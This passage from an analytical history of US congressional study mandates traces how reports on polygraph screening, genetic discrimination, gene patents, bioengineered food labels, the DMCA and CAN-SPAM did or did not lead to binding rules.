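*Polygraphs: requested February 1983; delivered November 1983; requested study; statute on private employers June 1988, final rules March 1991, with no lasting ban on federal screening; 5.4 years from request to the statute, 4.6 from delivery; traced loosely, through its evidence on screening.*

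### The Energy Department and the 2002 polygraph study

In 1999 Congress again turned to federal polygraph screening. It feared that China had obtained American nuclear weapon designs, and it ordered the Department of Energy to test staff in sensitive jobs. Scientists at the weapons laboratories objected, and in 2001 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences began to review the evidence. That December, before the study was finished, Congress used the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2002 to require the department to propose rules for a new polygraph programme within six months of receiving the results, and to take the results into account.

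The panel reported in October 2002. It judged that polygraph tests could distinguish lying from truth-telling about specific incidents at rates well above chance, though well below perfection. Its case against screening was largely arithmetical. It imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test more accurate than the evidence justified. The examiner can set the pass mark strictly or leniently:

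| Pass mark | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 |
| Lenient, to limit false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 |

With the strict setting, some 1,600 people would fail, and the department would have to investigate them all to find eight spies. With the lenient setting, it would clear eight spies. Spies are so rare that no pass mark avoids both problems.

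In April 2003 the department proposed to keep its existing programme almost unchanged. It argued that an imperfect test was still useful alongside other checks, and that Congress had told it to minimise the risk of disclosing secrets. This response to the study was lawful, since an agency can consider evidence and still disagree about what follows from it. Members of the panel and senators from New Mexico, where two of the laboratories are, criticised the proposal. In September the deputy secretary, Kyle McSlarrow, told a Senate committee that the department would cut the number of people subject to routine testing from more than 20,000 to about 4,500.

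The department published a revised proposal in January 2005 and a final rule on 29 September 2006. The final rule ended general polygraph screening of applicants and employees without a specific cause. It kept the test for cases in which a security review raised concerns and for some random checks.

The linked rule forced the department to act but did not determine what it did. The deadline covered only a proposal, so the department could meet it by proposing what it already had. The order still helped critics, because the department had to defend its programme in public against the Academy's figures. The programme shrank after senators who oversaw the laboratories took up the criticism. Without them, the same order might well have produced a rule that changed nothing.

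*Energy Department polygraphs: ordered December 2001; delivered October 2002; linked rule; final rule September 2006; 4.8 years from order, 4.0 from delivery; traced.*

### How much influence OTA had

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* counts the many items of legislation the agency influenced as part of its legacy. OTA was closing when it made this claim, and it wanted to be remembered well. The surveillance, matching and polygraph laws support a modest version of the claim. For each law, OTA documented a problem that members of Congress were already trying to solve, and those members used its findings to persuade others, but people outside OTA settled most of the terms. These laws are among OTA's better-known successes, so they are weak evidence of how often its other reports had any effect.

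In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argued that OTA's neutrality came more from whom it served than from its experts' professional standards. Unlike a president's advisers, who work for one person with one programme, OTA served two parties and dozens of committees. Any of them could turn against it, so its safest course was to favour none. Members could trust its work, but few needed the agency enough to fight hard for it. Neutrality also reduced its direct effect on laws, since a report that both supporters and opponents can cite is unlikely to decide a vote.

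### Criticism and closure

The most common complaint about OTA was that it was slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that its reports too often came well after Congress had decided. A study that takes one to two years is hard to fit into a two-year Congress. OTA's supporters replied that its staff also gave briefings, testified and wrote shorter memoranda while a study was under way. The timing was good in these three well-known cases. For example, OTA delivered its polygraph memorandum in nine months and its surveillance study a year before the Act.

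Accusations of bias did OTA more damage. In 1984 it published a sceptical paper on President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused an OTA division of putting the political goal of discrediting the plan ahead of balanced analysis, though it praised the agency's independence and quality controls overall. OTA's director asked three experts to review the paper. They commended it and advised him not to withdraw it, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. Rush Holt, a physicist and former member of Congress, later defended the paper, saying OTA had judged that the technology would not work as its backers claimed.

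Some of the distrust came from how studies were requested. Democrats controlled the House throughout OTA's active life until 1995, so every House committee chair who could request a study was a Democrat. The evenly divided board, which had to approve each project, was a partial safeguard.

The deciding argument for closing OTA was that it duplicated other agencies' work. Ron Packard, the Republican who led the House subcommittee on Congress's own budget, said in 1995 that OTA had done a good job but that GAO, the Congressional Research Service and others could do the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO employed auditors rather than scientists and that the Research Service was busy answering members' questions. Later events support Inouye's view. Congress used the National Academies more often for a while but then returned to its earlier level, and GAO did not publish a technology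 assessment until 2002.

Republicans had won both chambers in 1994 on a promise of smaller government, and Congress's own budget was an obvious place to start cutting. OTA cost about $22 million a year. Amo Houghton, a Republican on its board, proposed moving it into the Congressional Research Service with 50 fewer jobs and a budget of $15 million, but Senate appropriators objected that the merger would harm the Service. The plan failed, and OTA closed on 29 September 1995.

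Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so it could reopen the agency by appropriating money and appointing a board. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final spending act for 2020 included no money for it.

### GAO's technology assessments

In 2001 congressional negotiators told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial technology assessment. GAO produced a study of fingerprint, face and other biometric checks at the border in November 2002. The Congressional Research Service counts 16 GAO assessments between 2002 and 2019. Congress directed this work through the reports that accompany spending bills, without giving GAO specific statutory authority for it. In 2019 GAO created a separate office for science and technology, with 49 analysts and a plan to reach 140.

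GAO has since published assessments on subjects including quantum computing, forensic algorithms, fusion energy and generative AI. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's whole budget by about half, but the act Congress passed that November kept it roughly level.

When GAO makes a recommendation to an agency in an audit, the law requires only that the head of the agency tell Congress in writing what the agency will do about it. GAO's newer technology assessments usually offer policy options instead, as OTA's did, so no official has to reply to them. It is hard to find a binding rule that came from one of these assessments.

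## Genetics: from the first OTA reports to food labelling

In 1976, thirty members of the House of Representatives asked OTA to study recombinant DNA, the technique of joining DNA from different organisms in a laboratory. Congress later requested or ordered studies of genetic testing at work, patents on genetic tests, and labels on genetically modified food. Only the food labelling law required a rule as well as a study, and the rule appeared less than two and a half years later. The law against genetic discrimination came 25 years after the first report on genetic testing at work.

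### Recombinant DNA

Biologists warned about recombinant DNA before politicians did. In 1974 a group of them asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments, in case a modified bacterium escaped and spread disease. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines that banned the riskiest experiments and set safety precautions for the others. Johnson (1982) noted in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that other federal agencies adopted them for the research they supported and that most companies followed them voluntarily. A university that broke the guidelines could lose its federal grants, but a company that paid for its own research could ignore them.

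Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977, mostly to close that gap. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission to regulate the research. Biologists and universities lobbied hard against the bills, and new experiments suggested that the standard laboratory strain of bacteria could barely survive in the human gut. Members also disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter local rules, such as those in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill before the end of the year, and none of the bills became law.

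OTA published *Impacts of Applied Genetics* in April 1981. According to the report, the thirty representatives could not start an assessment on their own, but committees of both chambers had written in support of a broader study. The report covered industrial microbes, crops and livestock as well as safety. NIH had already relaxed its guidelines by then, and OTA noted that nobody had yet demonstrated any harm from genetic engineering. The report's options for Congress ranged from leaving the matter to NIH to regulating all genetic engineering by statute. Congress passed no law in response.

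The White House issued the main federal policy, the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, in June 1986. It judged existing laws largely sufficient and divided the work among the agencies that already enforced them. The Food and Drug Administration took food and drugs, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) took crops and livestock, and the Environmental Protection Agency took pesticides and some microbes. Officials had begun drafting the framework in 1984, during a dispute over a plan to spray modified bacteria on crops to protect them from frost. A judge blocked that experiment after opponents sued.

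The framework was a policy statement, but agencies carried it out by writing binding rules under existing laws. In June 1987, for example, USDA began to require permits for moving or releasing modified organisms that might be plant pests. OTA's 1981 report had no obvious part in the framework or the rules. OTA's work did influence how people described the subject. *Biotechnology Regulation* (1989), a law review article, cited a later OTA report for its definition of biotechnology.

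*Recombinant DNA: requested 1976; delivered April 1981; requested study; no statute, but first binding rules under existing law June 1987; about 11 years from request, 6.2 from delivery; followed.*

### Genetic discrimination

In 1980, newspapers reported that some chemical companies were testing workers for inherited traits, including the sickle cell trait, which in the United States is most common among Black people. The companies could present the tests as a way to protect workers whose genes might make them unusually sensitive to certain chemicals. Critics worried that employers would turn these workers away instead of making the workplace safer. The House science committee asked OTA to examine the tests.

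OTA published its first report on genetic testing at work in April 1983. It had surveyed large companies, utilities and unions in 1982. Only six of the 366 that replied were using such tests, though another 59 expected to use them within five years or thought they might. OTA judged that none of the tests was good enough for routine use at work. Its second report, in October 1990, included a new survey, which again found few employers testing their workers.

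These findings gave Congress little reason to hurry. OTA had counted the employers who used genetic tests, but Congress eventually passed a law mostly because people feared what employers and insurers might do with much better tests.

Representative Louise Slaughter introduced the first bill to ban genetic discrimination in health insurance in 1995, the year OTA closed. She thought it simple and uncontroversial, but the House did not hold a hearing on the subject for another six years. Congress enacted part of the idea in 1996, in the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act. Employers' group health plans could no longer treat a genetic result as a pre-existing condition unless the person had been ill, or charge one member more than another because of it. The Act still let an insurer raise the premium for the whole group, did little for people who bought their own insurance, and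 did not cover hiring or firing.

About twelve of the 25 years passed between OTA's first report and the first bill in Congress on genetic discrimination by insurers. Congress then took about twelve more to pass one.

Several things besides OTA's reports helped move the bill forward. The Human Genome Project published a draft of the human genetic sequence in 2000, and genetic testing became a realistic prospect for ordinary patients. This gave scientists their own reason to want a law, because fear of discrimination could keep people from taking tests or joining research, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA)* explains. There were also real cases. In 2001 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, sued a railway that had secretly tested employees who complained of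 wrist injuries. Campaigners pressed for the law throughout. NWI, a workers' rights group, told the EEOC that its legal director had worked for the law for twelve years and had co-founded the main coalition behind it.

Employers' groups and some insurers opposed the bill, arguing that documented cases were rare, that disability law already covered many of them, and that a new law would invite lawsuits. OTA's surveys had found little testing, which gave the first argument some support. Supporters replied that people were already avoiding tests, so waiting for more cases would do harm.

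The Senate unanimously passed versions of the bill in 2003 and 2005, but the House's Republican leaders did not bring either to a vote. After Democrats won control of the House, Slaughter reintroduced the bill in January 2007 with 143 cosponsors. The House Committee on Education and Labor approved it, although some members added minority views to its report, and the House passed it that April. President Bush signed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act on 21 May 2008.

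The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers from using genetic information, including family medical history, to decide eligibility or premiums. It also bars employers with at least 15 employees from using it in decisions about jobs and pay, and generally from asking for it. The Act does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. Congress gave the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission one year to write the employment rules, and the agency published them on 9 November 2010, almost 18 months late.

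OTA's contribution to the Act is hard to see. The findings that Congress wrote into it cover the genome, past sterilisation laws, sickle cell testing and a court case about secret tests at a federal laboratory, and do not mention OTA. OTA's reports supplied some of the earliest figures on workplace testing and may well have informed the people who drafted the first bills, but the evidence of influence is weaker than it is for the polygraph law.

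*Genetic discrimination: requested by 1982; delivered April 1983, with a second report October 1990; requested studies; partial statute August 1996, main statute May 2008, employment rules November 2010; about 26 years from the first request to the main statute, 25.1 from the first delivery and 17.6 from the second; followed.*

### The commission due in 2014

The U.S. Congress' *Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008* (2008) also ordered a study. Civil rights law often lets people sue over disparate impact, which is when a policy harms one group more than others, even unintentionally. Section 208 ruled out such claims for genetic information. Supporters of the Act and employers had disagreed about whether to allow them, and Congress postponed the question. A Genetic Nondiscrimination Study Commission would be set up six years later to review the science and recommend whether to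 allow the claims.

That date was 21 May 2014. The leaders of both parties in Congress, and of the two relevant committees, were each supposed to choose a member of the commission. *Disparate Impacts and GINA*, a law article written ten years after the Act, reported that a reasonable search had turned up no sign that they had appointed anyone or that any work had begun. No report from the commission has appeared since.

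The failure is not surprising, because the order did not take effect until several elections later and relied on congressional leaders, whom no agency or court was likely to press. If the leaders did nothing, the ban on these claims stayed in place, which suited employers. The campaigners had already won the main law, so they probably had less reason to push for the study.

*Genetic commission: ordered May 2008, to start May 2014; apparently never convened; study-only; none by December 2026.*

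### Second opinions on genetic tests

Myriad Genetics, a Utah company, held patents on BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes whose harmful variants greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Because Myriad enforced its patents, an American woman who tested positive generally could not have another laboratory check the result before deciding on surgery. Representative Debbie Wasserman Schultz, who had had breast cancer and carried a BRCA variant, wanted to let other laboratories provide second opinions without infringing the patents. Congress agreed only to a study, in section 27 of the Leahy-Smith America Invents Act, the patent reform that President Obama signed on 16 September 2011.

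The section gave the patent office nine months. The office had to consider ways of providing independent tests, their effect on patent holders, how the lack of them affected patients, and the role of cost and insurance. It held hearings but announced that it would miss the June 2012 deadline. In August, according to the USPTO's *AIA Studies and Reports*, the Department of Commerce wrote to the judiciary committees that the comments were too complex and varied for a final report yet. The office held another public meeting in January 2013. The draft then went to other agencies, including NIH. Noonan, a patent lawyer who followed the study, reported that they had "diverse views" on it.

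Meanwhile, the Supreme Court decided much of the question. In March 2012, in *Mayo v. Prometheus*, it rejected patents on a method of adjusting a drug's dose according to its level in the blood, because they claimed a law of nature. In June 2013, in *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics*, it held that a company cannot patent a naturally occurring stretch of DNA merely by isolating it. DNA made in the laboratory by copying only the working parts of a gene could still qualify for a patent. Other laboratories announced BRCA tests within days. Myriad sued some of them over its remaining patents, but courts refused to stop the tests while the cases continued, and Myriad later settled.

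The patent office delivered its report in September 2015, more than three years late. SLW's *USPTO Report on State of Confirmatory Genetic Testing* quotes the office's statement that the two rulings had "dramatically changed" the patent landscape. The office now thought it unlikely that patents and licences could give one company the exclusive right to provide a diagnostic test. IPWatchdog criticised this conclusion for relying on a broad reading of the Court's decisions. The special exemption that had prompted the study no longer seemed necessary. The rulings did not settle the questions about cost and insurance, since a second test is of little use to a patient who cannot pay for it.

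Noonan (2015) suspected that officials had waited until the rulings made the report less controversial. The disagreement among agencies is enough to explain the delay, though both may have played a part. Because of the delay, Congress received advice about a law that the Court had already changed. The Myriad ruling does not count as a binding rule here, and it came from a lawsuit filed in 2009, before Congress ordered the study.

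*Genetic test patents: ordered September 2011; delivered September 2015; study-only; none by December 2026.*

### Labels on bioengineered food

The National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard, which President Obama signed on 29 July 2016, gave USDA a year to study labels and two years to issue a rule. Congress was under pressure to act because Vermont had begun to require labels on genetically engineered food that same month, and food companies feared having to comply with a different law in every state. The Act overrode state labelling laws and set one national standard.

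The remaining dispute was about how the labels should look. Consumer groups wanted plain words on the package, while many food companies thought such words would look like a warning. The Act therefore let each manufacturer choose text, a symbol or a digital link, in practice a QR code that shoppers scan with a phone. Critics doubted that shoppers would use the codes, so Congress ordered the study to find out whether they could. If the secretary of agriculture concluded that digital links did not give shoppers sufficient access, the department had to change the rule to provide "additional and comparable options".

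The consulting firm Deloitte carried out the study and gave the department its results on 27 July 2017, two days before the deadline. The department released them on 6 September, after the Center for Food Safety, an advocacy group, sued for them (Daily Intake, *GMO Labeling Law Update*, 2017).

For USDA's *Study of Electronic or Digital Link Disclosure* (2017), researchers gathered answers online from nearly 1,000 people and carried out more than 150 observations or long interviews. Every participant wanted to know whether food was bioengineered. Some of the main results were:

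| What the researchers examined | Result |
|---|---|
| Participants who raised no problem that might stop them using a link | 62% |
| Observed shoppers who struggled with scanning apps | 85% |
| People in 40 long interviews who recognised the link and connected it with food information | None |
| Stores with a scanner that shoppers could use, of 42 visited | None |
| Small retailers without Wi-Fi for customers | 63% |

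Most people expected no trouble using the codes, but when researchers watched shoppers try, nearly all failed to get the information. This gap is the most useful finding, because a survey alone would have made the codes look much better than they were. The researchers thought better implementation could solve the problems, and proposed public education, easier apps, and a telephone or text-message option for people without a smartphone or a good connection.

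USDA proposed a rule in May 2018, received about 14,000 comments and published the final version on 21 December, almost five months late. In it, USDA's Agricultural Marketing Service reported the secretary's conclusion that shoppers would not have sufficient access through digital links "under ordinary shopping conditions at this time". The agency therefore gave manufacturers a fourth option, which was to print an instruction to send a text message. But companies could still print only a QR code and the telephone number that the Act already required. The agency argued that the Act did not let it remove the digital option. Labelling became mandatory on 1 January 2022.

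Grocers and campaigners, including the Center for Food Safety, had sued in July 2020. In September 2022 a federal district court in California ruled that the agency had misread the Act, which required it to fix the digital option, for example by adding a text-message instruction beside the code, and did not allow it to create a separate fourth option. But the judge left both provisions in force while the agency reconsidered them, because removing them would disrupt the food industry.

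The plaintiffs appealed, and in *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* (2025) the Ninth Circuit decided that the two provisions had to be struck down, with enough notice for companies to change their packaging. The department had not appealed the ruling that the provisions were unlawful, so the court considered only the remedy. The lower court had worried that shoppers would lose information, but the appeals court cited the secretary's own finding that the codes gave inadequate access. The court thus used the study against the department, seven years after the department had used it to write the rule.

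The appeals court also rejected an exemption for highly refined foods, a subject the study had not covered. The 2018 rule did not require a label if tests could not detect modified genetic material, as is often the case with refined sugar and oil. The judges held that a food can contain such material even if a particular test fails to detect it. They added that USDA could still set a minimum amount below which no label is necessary.

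On 3 August 2026 the district court ordered that all three provisions would lose force on 1 January 2028. USDA had asked for another year for the provisions on digital links and text messages, but the judge refused. Zimmerman (2026) reported in *More ultraprocessed foods could carry GMO labels after court ruling* that the change could bring labels to crisps and fizzy drinks made with refined oil or sugar. The deadline applies even if USDA issues no new rule, in which case companies will have to use the text or symbol (Haynes Boone, *Court Orders January 2028 Deadline for Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rule Changes*, 2026). USDA had planned to propose a new definition of bioengineered food in August, but by the 26th it had not sent a draft to the White House for review.

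USDA is also repeating the study. According to *USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline Takes Shape* (Begley, Schultz and Howard, 2026), the department expects the results in the winter of 2026–27, a proposed rule on digital labels in the spring and a final rule in the autumn. The new results could well differ from Deloitte's. In September 2017, the month USDA published those results, Apple built a code scanner into the iPhone's camera, which removed the need for the apps that most shoppers had struggled to use. QR codes have since become common in restaurants. But shoppers still may not connect a code on a cereal box with genetic engineering.

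The study led to the rule's text-message option, and it was later the plaintiffs' best evidence against the QR code. The deadline also worked better than the open-ended requests of the 1980s, but food labelling was an easier task than genetic discrimination because Congress had already settled the main question and the companies that the rule would bind wanted a national standard.

*Bioengineered food: ordered July 2016; delivered July 2017; linked rule, with a duty to act on an unfavourable finding; final rule December 2018, with three provisions void from January 2028; 2.4 years from order, 1.4 from delivery; traced.*

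## The internet: studies and direct orders to regulate in the same laws, 1998 to 2013

The food labelling law ordered a study and a rule on the same question. Two laws about the internet, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 and the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, ordered studies of some questions and rules on others. Each law came from one Congress and covered one technology, so comparing orders within a law is fairer than comparing laws passed decades apart. Within about two years, agencies had carried out the four main orders to write rules. The two laws also led to seven reports on questions that Congress had left open. One led to a binding rule, four years after the order.

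### The Digital Millennium Copyright Act

President Clinton signed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act on 28 October 1998. It bans breaking the digital locks, such as passwords and encryption, that control access to copyrighted works, and it bans selling tools for breaking them. The ban on selling tools began at once, and the ban on breaking locks began two years later. Congress put off several related disputes by ordering studies.

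| Question | Order | Deadline | Completed | Binding result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an exemption from the ban | Rule, repeated every three years | October 2000 | October 2000 | Exemptions from the day the ban began |
| Copyright in online teaching | Report | April 1999 | May 1999 | TEACH Act, November 2002 |
| Effect of the ban on encryption research | Joint report | October 1999 | Spring 2000 | None |
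| Resale of downloads, and copies in computer memory | Joint report | October 2000 | March and August 2001 | None |
| Legal protection for boat hull designs | Two joint reports | 1999 and 2000 | One, in 2003 | Congress made the protection permanent in 1999 |

Congress protected boat hull designs for a two-year trial period and ordered two studies of the results. In 1999, without waiting for the findings, it made the protection permanent, dropped one study and postponed the other, according to the U.S. Copyright Office.

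The exemptions came from a dispute between committees. The judiciary committees had approved a flat ban. The House Commerce Committee feared that publishers might lock up material that students and researchers had been free to use, so it added a "fail-safe" mechanism. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2000), the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, had two years to find out which lawful uses the ban would obstruct. The register then recommended exemptions to the Librarian of Congress, who issued the rule.

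The office received 235 comments and 129 replies, and heard 34 witnesses over five days. Anyone who wanted an exemption had to prove substantial harm; otherwise the ban would apply in full. The process therefore worked much like a default trigger, because people who wanted exemptions needed the office to finish on time. The librarian published the rule one day before the ban began. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, it exempted lists of websites blocked by filtering software and works behind locks that no longer worked properly.

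The librarian has to repeat this process every three years, and the tenth round opened in June 2026. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports that the register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew enough opposition to need a full review.

The librarian can let people break a lock but cannot let anyone sell them the tool to do it, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026). Congress has also overruled the librarian. In 2012 the librarian ended the exemption for unlocking newly bought mobile phones for use on another network, and in 2014 Congress restored it by statute.

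### Three copyright reports

Only the report on online teaching led to a law. Since 1976 schools had been able to broadcast some copyrighted works to classrooms without permission. The exemption covered performing and displaying a work but not copying it, and a computer network copies a work into the memory of the machines it passes through. The exemption also applied mainly to students in classrooms, while online courses were meant for students elsewhere.

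In 1997, members of Congress introduced bills to update the exemption. In April 1998, the U.S. Copyright Office sent three senators wording for a narrow amendment and a proposal to study the harder issues. The Senate ordered the study but left out the amendment. In her law review article, Gasaway, a law professor and librarian, gave education and library groups most of the credit for getting even the study.

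Congress allowed six months, and the office was 27 days late. Publishers and film companies told it that online teaching was flourishing under existing law and could become a valuable market for them. Teachers said that copyright owners were often impossible to find, slow to answer or too expensive. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Report on Copyright and Digital Distance Education* (1999) took a middle position. The office wanted to leave licensing to the market, but it advised Congress to:

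- drop the requirement for a physical classroom;
- cover the temporary copies that a network makes;
- allow "reasonable and limited portions" of films and other works that the old exemption left out;
- let teachers store material on a server for students to view later;
- make schools use technology that limits further copying.

Senators Orrin Hatch and Patrick Leahy introduced the Technology, Education and Copyright Harmonization (TEACH) Act in March 2001. At the Senate hearing on the bill, Hatch thanked the Copyright Office for the report "upon which it is based". The House Judiciary Committee's *Technology, Education, and Copyright Harmonization Act of 2001* (2002) also traces the bill to the report, and all the main recommendations became law. Congress made one notable change by requiring non-profit schools to be accredited, though the office had seen no need to alter which institutions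 qualified. The Act ordered another study, on technology for protecting digital works.

The bill had little opposition by then. Its sponsors had negotiated the text with both sides, and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that copyright owners were earning very little from the uses the bill would make free. Even so, it became law only as part of a larger bill on the Justice Department, which President Bush signed on 2 November 2002.

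*Online teaching: ordered October 1998; delivered May 1999; study-only; statute November 2002; 4.0 years from order, 3.4 from delivery; traced, for an amendment proposed before the order.*

The encryption study could hardly have found anything, because it was due a year before the ban on breaking digital locks took effect. Researchers test encryption by trying to break it, so Congress had given them a limited exception to the ban. It told the Copyright Office and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department's telecommunications policy office, to report within a year on how the exception was working. The two agencies received 13 comments, and none identified any current effect. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Joint Study of Section 1201(g) of The Digital Millennium Copyright Act* therefore concluded that recommendations would be premature.

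Evidence appeared a year later, in April 2001, when Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, withdrew a paper on weaknesses in music protection technology after the recording industry warned him that he might be sued. Congress had ordered only one report, so neither agency had a duty to study the issue again. The rulemaking held every three years eventually produced a small exemption for security testing of music CDs in 2006 and a much broader one for security research in 2015.

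*Encryption research: ordered October 1998; delivered spring 2000; study-only; none by December 2026.*

The remaining report, known as the section 104 report, dealt with two older parts of copyright law, the first sale doctrine and section 117. The first sale doctrine lets the owner of a book sell it second-hand. Online retailers wanted the same right for downloads, provided that the seller deleted the original file. Section 117, which Congress took from CONTU's draft in 1980, covers running and backing up computer programs.

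Congress asked the Copyright Office and NTIA for a joint report, but they wrote separate ones. NTIA's *Report to Congress* (2001) concluded that it was too early to recommend anything. The Copyright Office made recommendations five months later. It opposed a right to resell downloads, because sending a file makes a perfect new copy and nobody can easily check that the seller has deleted the old one. *Statement of Marybeth Peters* (Peters, 2001), the register's testimony that December, explained two changes the office wanted. Music streaming stores a few seconds of sound in memory so that playback stays smooth, and some copyright owners wanted a further payment for those copies. The office asked Congress to let services make these copies without paying. It also asked Congress to close a possible loophole on backup copies. A court might decide that making a backup was fair use, the general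 exception in copyright law for reasonable copying, and the first sale doctrine might then let the owner sell the backup.

Congress enacted neither change. The loophole depended on what a court might decide in future, so members had little reason to hurry, and the two agencies had given them different advice. In 2013, however, a federal judge cited the report in ruling that an online marketplace for second-hand music files infringed copyright.

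*Section 104: ordered October 1998; delivered March and August 2001; study-only; none by December 2026.*

### The CAN-SPAM Act

By 2003, about half of all e-mail was spam. The CAN-SPAM Act (*108th Congress Public Law 187*), which President Bush signed on 16 December 2003, bans false sender details and misleading subject lines, and requires commercial senders to stop when a recipient asks them to. Congress gave most of the follow-up work to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. It gave the rule on messages to mobile phones to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies.

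| Question | Order | Deadline | Completed | Binding result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning labels on sexually explicit e-mail | Rule | 14 April 2004 | April 2004 | Label required in the subject line |
| Unwanted commercial messages to mobile phones | Rule | 11 September 2004 | August 2004, published in September | Ban without the recipient's consent |
| How to tell whether an e-mail is commercial | Rule | 16 December 2004 | December 2004, published in January 2005 | Legal test |
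| A national do-not-e-mail registry | Report, with power to create one | 16 June 2004 | 15 June 2004 | None |
| Rewards for people who identify spammers | Report | 16 September 2004 | September 2004 | None |
| Subject-line labels on all advertising | Report | 16 June 2005 | June 2005 | None |
| Whether the Act was working | Report | 16 December 2005 | December 2005 | None on senders |

The agencies finished the reports about as punctually as the rules, so delay does not explain the difference.

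Supporters of the do-not-e-mail registry had in mind the National Do Not Call Registry, which had opened in June 2003 and which millions of people had used to stop sales calls. Congress told the FTC to produce a plan and timetable for an e-mail version and to explain any concerns. It also authorized the FTC to set up the registry after nine months without returning to Congress.

FTC staff consulted more than 80 people from over 50 organisations, demanded information from seven internet providers that controlled more than half of the consumer e-mail market, and hired three computer scientists. The FTC's *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004) considered three designs:

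- **A list of individual addresses.** Senders would have to check their mailing lists against it. Spammers could use it as a directory of working addresses, so people who signed up would probably get more spam.
- **A list of domains**, the part of an address after the @ sign. The FTC expected it to have no effect on spam.
- **A forwarding service.** All unsolicited advertising would pass through an independent company, which would deliver it only to people who had not opted out. The FTC thought this could do great damage to the e-mail system.

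None of the three could be enforced, because e-mail did not reliably show who had sent it. A telephone company could usually trace a sales call, but spammers forged their addresses. The commission voted 5–0 to issue the report and recommended working on authentication instead (FTC 2004). Authentication lets the receiving computer check that a message comes from the domain it names.

The commission did not begin the study with an open mind. In August 2003, before Congress ordered it, the commission's chairman, Timothy Muris, had said publicly that he would advise people not to bother signing up for a do-not-e-mail registry. The report disappointed Senator Charles Schumer, the registry's main supporter. But the commission's reasoning did not depend on Muris's opinion, and later events mostly support it. The industry developed authentication standards over the following decade, and in 2024 Google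 and Yahoo began to require them from anyone sending bulk e-mail to their users.

*Do-not-e-mail registry: ordered December 2003; delivered June 2004; study-only, with power to act; none by December 2026, on the study's advice.*

E-mail labels give the best comparison of the two approaches in the Act, because Congress ordered a rule for one kind of label and a study of another. It told the FTC to design a warning for sexually explicit e-mail within 120 days. Since May 2004, these messages have had to include the words "SEXUALLY-EXPLICIT" in the subject line unless the recipient has agreed to receive them. For ordinary advertising, Congress only asked the FTC to report whether it recommended a label such as "ADV". The FTC concluded that a compulsory label would not help it enforce the law. It expected spammers who already broke the law to ignore the label, and filters to block messages from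 honest companies that used it. One of the five commissioners, Jon Leibowitz, dissented.

The same objection applies to the explicit-content label, which became a binding rule anyway. Congress had not asked whether the label would work, so no official had a chance to advise against it. The FTC did enforce the rule, announcing cases against seven companies in 2005.

*Advertising labels: ordered December 2003; delivered June 2005; study-only; none by December 2026, on the study's advice.*

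The FTC was similarly cautious about rewards. It said they might persuade insiders to inform on spammers if the sums were large and Congress provided the money. Congress did not set up a reward program.

*Rewards: ordered December 2003; delivered September 2004; study-only; none by December 2026.*

In the last report, a general review of the Act, the FTC did not want the Act rewritten, but it asked Congress for wider powers to exchange evidence with foreign regulators because much spam came from abroad. Congress granted them in the US SAFE WEB Act of December 2006. That law does not count as a binding rule here because it imposed no new duties on people who send e-mail. The FTC had also been asking for the powers before it wrote the report.

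*Effect of the Act: ordered December 2003; delivered December 2005; study-only; none on senders by December 2026.*

### Why the reports led to so few rules

Agencies wrote the rules that Congress ordered, but mostly went no further when it ordered only a report. Congress usually orders a rule when its members agree on what they want, and a study when they disagree or doubt that an idea will work, so ordering a registry would not necessarily have produced a working one. Comparing orders within each of the two laws controls for the year and the technology, but not for how much members agreed.

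Only three of the seven reports clearly recommended that Congress legislate: those on online teaching, section 104 and the effect of the CAN-SPAM Act. Congress passed laws on two of those subjects, although one law gave powers to the FTC rather than imposing duties on anyone else. The other four reports either advised against a new rule, found too little evidence, or described a scheme without pressing for it.

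A study that advises against regulating is useful if the advice is sound. The registry report helped Congress and the public because it stopped a popular idea that would probably have increased spam, yet it would count as a failure if studies were judged only by whether they led to rules. Advice that it is too early to regulate is weaker, because it is useful only if somebody looks again later. The encryption study had no follow-up, whereas the rulemaking on exemptions is repeated every three years.

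### Children's privacy

The FTC wrote the best-known report on children's privacy, *Privacy Online*, under its general power to investigate and publish, without an order or request from Congress. The agency had held workshops on online privacy since 1995 and sent Congress the report in June 1998. The report still shows how fast Congress can act on a study.

FTC staff had surveyed about 1,400 websites that March, including 212 aimed at children. Of the children's sites, 89% collected personal information from children, but only 23% told children to ask a parent first, and fewer than 10% gave parents any control over the information. The FTC recommended a law requiring parental consent. Senator Richard Bryan introduced one in July, and on 21 October President Clinton signed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act as part of a large spending law. Congress gave the FTC a year to write the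 rules, and the FTC published them in the Federal Register in November 1999.

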